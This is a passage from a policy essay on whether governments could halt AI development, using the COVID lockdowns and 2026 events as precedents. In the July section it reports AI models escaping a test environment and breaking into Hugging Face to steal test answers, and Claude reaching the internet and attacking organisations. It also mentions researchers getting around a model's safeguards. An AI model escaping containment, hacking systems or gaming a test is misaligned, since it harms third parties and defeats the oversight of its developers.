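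The eviction and vaccine rulings are the most serious obstacles, because a president in a hurry would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government wide powers over goods, software and technology that leave the country, and over technology that companies share with foreign employees inside it. The act also exempts these decisions from most public consultation requirements and much of the usual court review. The government could therefore cut off foreigners' access to a model or a chip within days. However, a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff is not exporting anything. An agency that used export law to stop that training would have to stretch it much as the CDC stretched public health law to ban evictions.

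Other national security laws have similar gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats that come at least partly from abroad, and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not allow the president to impose tariffs. A president might try to send chips elsewhere under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the order to keep meat plants open, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence and has no provision for banning a technology. President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress.

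Judges tend to defer to presidents on national security, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the major questions doctrine should not apply there. Even if the courts eventually ended a halt, it could last for a while first. The CDC's ban on evictions survived for most of a year, although the vaccine rule lasted only about ten weeks. A government that wanted a few months to negotiate with China might accept the risk of losing in court.

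Congress could remove most of these problems by passing a law that clearly authorises a halt, since the major questions doctrine applies only when a law is unclear. Congress can act quickly, as it did when it passed the CARES Act within weeks in March 2020. The courts have therefore made a president more dependent on Congress's support, which is easier to get in an obvious emergency than in a disputed one.

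### Does it matter whether the lockdowns worked?

*In Covid's wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes the best-known academic case against the American response. Macedo and Lee argue that experts had doubted the value of measures such as lockdowns before the pandemic, then quickly adopted them after China locked down Wuhan. In their account, people who could work from home supported rules that mainly harmed people who could not, and treated critics as dangerous. The harms they list include lost schooling, worse mental health, unemployment, inflation and public debt. They also find that American states with stricter rules did not have lower death rates as a result.

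Wendy Parmet, a professor of public health law, replies in *Reflections and Revisionism* (Parmet, 2026). She is defending her own side, since she helped write a March 2020 open letter from public health experts that the book criticises. She accepts that the restrictions worked less well than many people had hoped, but says comparisons between states are misleading because infections cross state lines. A strict state with a lax neighbour would keep importing cases, which would make its rules look useless. The comparisons also seem not to account for how well people obeyed the rules. She cites a 2024 review that found lockdowns reduced the harm from COVID-19 but had notable unwanted effects, and another study that found fewer deaths in states with stricter rules.

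Parmet also criticizes the main alternative, the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020. Its signatories wanted to protect vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life and built up immunity. But more than 176 million Americans had at least one condition that put them at higher risk, so more than half the population would have needed protection from the rest.

The evidence on voluntary distancing weakens part of both cases. If Goolsbee and Syverson are right that most Americans stayed away from businesses by choice, then the orders did not prevent most of the infections that distancing prevented, or cause most of the economic damage. The critics have a stronger case on school closures, because parents could not keep sending children to a closed school.

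Even so, lockdowns were politically possible. Within weeks, governments had imposed them on about 3.9 billion people. If Macedo and Lee are right that the evidence for lockdowns was poor, governments were willing to close businesses on weaker grounds than lockdown supporters believed. That would make 2020 a stronger counterexample to the claim that large industries are impossible to halt, but a worse model for how to decide on a halt.

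Beliefs about the lockdowns' results affect whether governments can order another halt. Opponents of the restrictions have since gained power in the United States, where Jay Bhattacharya, one of the declaration's three leaders, directs the National Institutes of Health. In Britain, the official inquiry concluded that the first lockdown should have come sooner. Officials in the two countries could therefore draw opposite lessons from the lockdowns.

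Parmet notes that many states reopened bars and restaurants before schools, and that Nevada reopened casinos while it still limited worship. She takes this as evidence of the hospitality industry's influence. If she is right, business pressure failed to prevent the closures but helped decide which ones ended first. AI companies have more money than hospitality businesses and are easier to organise, so their influence might be clearest when a halt came up for renewal.

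### COVID in the argument about AI

Gary Bauer, a conservative activist and former presidential candidate, uses the lockdowns as a warning in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (September 2026). Writing before the midterm elections, he asks whether alarm about AI is "this election year's COVID". He accepts that both the virus and AI are dangerous, but believes Democrats used the virus to shut down the economy under President Trump and are now using AI for the same purpose. He adds that China is six to nine months behind, so a sudden stop would benefit Beijing.

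Bauer's history is selective, because Republican governors also locked down, including those of Ohio, Texas and Florida, and Trump himself urged Americans to stay at home in March 2020. His suspicion is still important evidence about politics, because it is the kind of partisan reaction to AI that one of Krakovna's readers feared. Some voters who feel that officials misled them about one emergency will be slower to believe in the next. Bauer's argument also assumes that public alarm could stop the AI boom, since otherwise he would have little reason to warn against that alarm.

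Supporters of a halt draw the opposite lesson from precedent. *AI pause the case for ASAP* (Grace, 2026) argues that AI developers should pause as soon as possible, even if the greatest danger is still to come. Some people want to save a pause for later, on the assumption that the world has limited "pausing credit". Grace replies that a first pause would make a second more likely, because governments would have built the machinery for pausing and the public would have seen that halting AI is possible.

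Commenters on LessWrong immediately raised COVID as a counterexample. One doubted that countries were as well prepared for a pandemic as they had been in 2020, given the politics of the restrictions and the several years that opponents of the lockdowns had had to organise. This commenter argued that repeating a measure gets easier only if people agree afterwards that it was effective and fair and that its benefits exceeded its costs. Another commenter thought that pausing while the risk was low could discredit the idea, and that an early pause was about as likely to hurt a later one as to help it.

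Others defended Grace's view, arguing that people now know they can adapt quickly to restrictions and that governments learned from the American vaccine programme how to develop and distribute vaccines fast. One commenter also argued that a halt to AI research, unlike a lockdown, would barely disturb ordinary life and would become an abstract political question, with effects that almost nobody could observe directly.

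That seems right for a halt that leaves existing AI running, apart from falling share prices and lost jobs among people who build chips and data centres. People tired of distancing but not of masks, so such a halt would probably tire the public much less than a lockdown. The American laws that followed the lockdowns also came from voters who had lived under the restrictions, and few voters would live under this one. But a government would probably also miss the early surge of support that lockdowns had, and its main opponents would be companies with a lot to lose.

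The system Grace wants to build would also last only if governments kept paying for it. Even after the pandemic, some American health departments have lost staff and money. An agency that tracked AI chips would face the same risk if a halt ended without a catastrophe.

Another critic of Grace's post feared the opposite, that a halt would never end. An agency whose only job was to prevent accidents would have no reason to let the technology resume, and the commenter believed this had happened with nuclear power. The lockdowns show that emergency halts don't always become permanent, since governments lifted all of them and many legislatures made them harder to repeat. But ordinary people wanted their lives back and pressed for an end to the restrictions. If a halt to AI hardly affected them, they would have less reason to oppose it, but also less reason to demand its end.

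## What did governments do when AI looked dangerous in 2026?

Several events in 2026 made AI look more dangerous. Governments' responses are a partial test of the idea that a perceived emergency outweighs an industry's economic importance. In June, the US government took two of the most capable AI models offline. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown that the heads of three leading developers had asked for. The table shows what governments stopped after each event.

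| Trigger | What governments stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| June: researchers report a way around a model's safeguards | Two Anthropic models, for all users | 18 days |
| June: OpenAI prepares a model with similar abilities | General release of that model | A few weeks |
| July: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into another company's systems | Nothing | – |
| September: heads of AI companies call for a slowdown | Nothing | – |

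### Two models offline in one night

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests to do this. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

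Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order reached the company at 5:21 pm on a Friday and covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night but kept its older models running.

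The department used export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the government had used them against a particular frontier model. The order named only foreigners, but its effect was to cut off everyone, including Americans. A government can evidently withdraw a model from every country at once if it has jurisdiction over the company running the model. This would not work for models that anyone can download, because users would still have their copies.

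The order did not forbid Anthropic to train new models. It may have slowed some research, since employees who were not citizens could no longer use the company's best model. The department could hinder a laboratory that employs many foreigners by barring them from models still in development, without claiming power over training. But Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order would encourage Chinese-born researchers to return to China, which would help America's main rival.

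### Was there an emergency?

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work. It tested other models, including a Chinese one and a small one of its own, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was removed.

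Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not easily compare the two sides' evidence. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a partial way around the safeguards within hours of testing them. Nobody had found a general way around them. Anthropic says government researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

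Some observers suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop British people from using an American model. If officials mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, the order is weak evidence of how they would respond to an emergency.

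The administration's treatment of OpenAI suggests that officials did have security concerns. OpenAI was not involved in the feud, yet it limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, at first offering it only to government-approved partners. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, officials had decided that the model's abilities resembled those that had worried them in Anthropic's.

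Anthropic had also encouraged the fear by saying that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". In this case officials did act on a developer's warning, but they already understood the danger. Security agencies have dealt with foreign hackers for decades, and the Commerce Department had a law it could use within a day. Governments have no such experience with an AI system that escapes human control, and no law they could use against one that quickly.

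### The conditions for return

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns, but that it was unclear what this required. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

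The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious a method of getting around safeguards is. The draft considers how much the method adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Governments had no such agreed standard in June. But even a good one would measure only the danger of misuse, and a halt to development would mostly be a response to the danger of losing control.

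On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. As in the lockdowns, officials first exempted users they considered essential. Earlier in the year, the National Security Agency had similarly kept using Claude because it had no alternative, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reports.

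The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) observes that this returned the industry to roughly where it had been before the order. Anthropic, however, now planned to work more closely with the White House. A Commerce Department spokesman had already described the talks as a way to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security.

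Anthropic did not publish the cost of the shutdown, but it must have been tiny compared with the economy. If AI's value added grew 2.4-fold in 2026, to about $600 billion a year, stopping the entire American AI industry for 18 days would have cost about $30 billion, or 0.1 percent of a year's GDP. The actual loss came from just two Anthropic products. Both had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

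Anthropic itself had more to lose. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, who might hesitate to buy if the government could switch off its products at any time. According to Politico, Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so the administration had to compel him. Neither his resistance nor the company's valuation stopped the order, which is evidence against the idea that governments can't control rich AI companies. But the order was far from a test of whether a government would accept a large economic loss.

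Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government never applied it to every developer, and it let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 after a few weeks. Even under a general ban on new releases, companies could have kept training models for their own use.

### The July break-ins

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 and a more capable research prototype, had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a test OpenAI had set. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. Anthropic also said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

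These incidents were closer than the June report to what supporters of a halt fear, because the systems did harm their developers had not intended. Yet governments reacted more slowly. One likely reason is that there seemed to be nothing left to stop. By the time officials could have written an order, Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. In March 2020, by contrast, infections were doubling every few days and would keep doing so unless people changed their behaviour.

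OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of danger at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm that it had. A pledge like this lets the company that would bear the cost of a pause decide whether there is an emergency. Shutting down one prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell cost much less than pausing development would have.

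On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. The signatories worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing this down.

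The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The government's response to the petition therefore can't show whether it would order a halt. The petition was more like a request in January 2020 for more virus tests and protective equipment. Western governments mostly neglected such preparations and then locked down anyway, so a government that ignores a request to prepare may still take drastic action later.

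The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes three objections to the petition. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies "could just stop". Other critics suspected that established developers wanted rules that would keep out new competitors.

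Sinofsky's objection overlooks that the signatories wanted government help because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. The suspicion about motives is harder to dispel. Many of the people warning about AI make their living from it, whereas the epidemiologists who advised ministers in 2020 did not own the businesses that would gain or lose from a lockdown. This gives a politician who dislikes the warnings an easy reason to ignore them. But the same doubt applies to reassurance. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom".

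### Trump's refusal

The September proposal went further than the petition. Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also asked the government for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could coordinate on safety. Even a voluntary slowdown may therefore need the government's permission. Shortly before, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no laboratory had made AI follow people's intentions well enough to keep increasing its power at full speed.

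Reporters asked Trump about the proposed AI slowdown on 13 September. He said that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. A few days earlier, he had dismissed fears of human extinction.

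Trump's stated reasons were rivalry with China and disbelief in the danger. He did not say that AI had become too important to the economy to slow down, although David Sacks, his former adviser, had made that argument. Trump may have had economic reasons he didn't mention. Midterm elections were approaching and much of the stock market was tied to AI, so he had an obvious motive to avoid frightening investors, but competition with China was easier to defend in public than protecting share prices.

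Someone who does not believe in a danger will reject a costly response to it whether the industry is large or small, so Trump's refusal is poor evidence that size makes a halt impossible. It can't show the opposite either, because nobody knows what he would have done if he had believed Amodei. Warnings from the people who build frontier AI did not convince him there was an emergency. British officials also doubted the forecasts Ferguson's team gave them in early March 2020, but they could watch hospitals in Italy fill up, and they changed policy within two weeks. Trump still had not changed his position in November, when he and Xi met in Shenzhen, two months after their summit in Washington.

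AI's share of GDP hardly changed between June and September, but its size could still explain why the same administration acted in one month and refused in the other, because the two measures differed greatly in scale. The measure it took removed two new products for 18 days, while the one it refused would have slowed the whole industry for an unknown period. Officials might accept the first and reject the second purely because of the economic cost, even if they considered both dangers equally serious.

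Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that when Trump met Xi in Washington on 25 September, he said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is". He named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors usually act after someone has broken the law, so this approach might deter misuse but offers little protection against an irreversible accident.

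### Congress had bills but no votes

Members of Congress had made several AI proposals by mid-September, but none had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch" to shut systems down in an emergency. Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Josh Hawley, another Republican, had a safety bill.

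The bills show that members of both parties were concerned about AI. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before but did not expect to do it quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to Trump's opposition. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

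By 28 September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one to limit the effect of AI on household electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). This fits the view that politicians respond more readily to harm voters can see, such as a higher monthly bill, than to predictions of catastrophe.

Congress moved much faster on the CARES Act in March 2020, when it had the president's support and businesses were closing in every member's district. Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, so the Congress that meets in January may be more willing to regulate AI. But Democrats would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, including those of many Republicans, to override a Trump veto.

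### Beijing and Brussels

The Chinese government rejected the American executives' call for a slowdown but agreed to talk. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. He kept American limits on chip exports out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Two days later, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a broad agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible.

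The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an alert channel, while US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). That description treats cooperation as a way to develop the technology and does not suggest stopping it.

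Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that a week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

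An alert channel could still be useful. If one country's AI system escaped from a test and the other were alerted, it would have less reason to mistake the system's actions for a deliberate attack. But Western governments wasted most of the warning they had from China in early 2020. Faster warnings would help only if officials had already decided how to respond.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, responded most directly to the July disclosures. Since 2 August it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes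 loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

About five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had asked questions but had not opened a formal case. Economic dependence on the AI industry does not convincingly explain this pace. Both companies are American, so their investors and employees, who would lose most from restrictions, live mainly outside the EU. If an industry's share of the local economy were the main obstacle, the Commission would probably have moved faster than the US government, but the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic within days of the models' release. The department used a national security power that let it act first and negotiate afterwards, whereas the Commission has to establish that a company broke a rule.

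The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, so a developer with sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion and could go on training models afterward. The AI Act also may not cover the break-ins, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers disputed this in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. If the exemption applies, the Commission has little power over the stage of development that a halt would need to stop.
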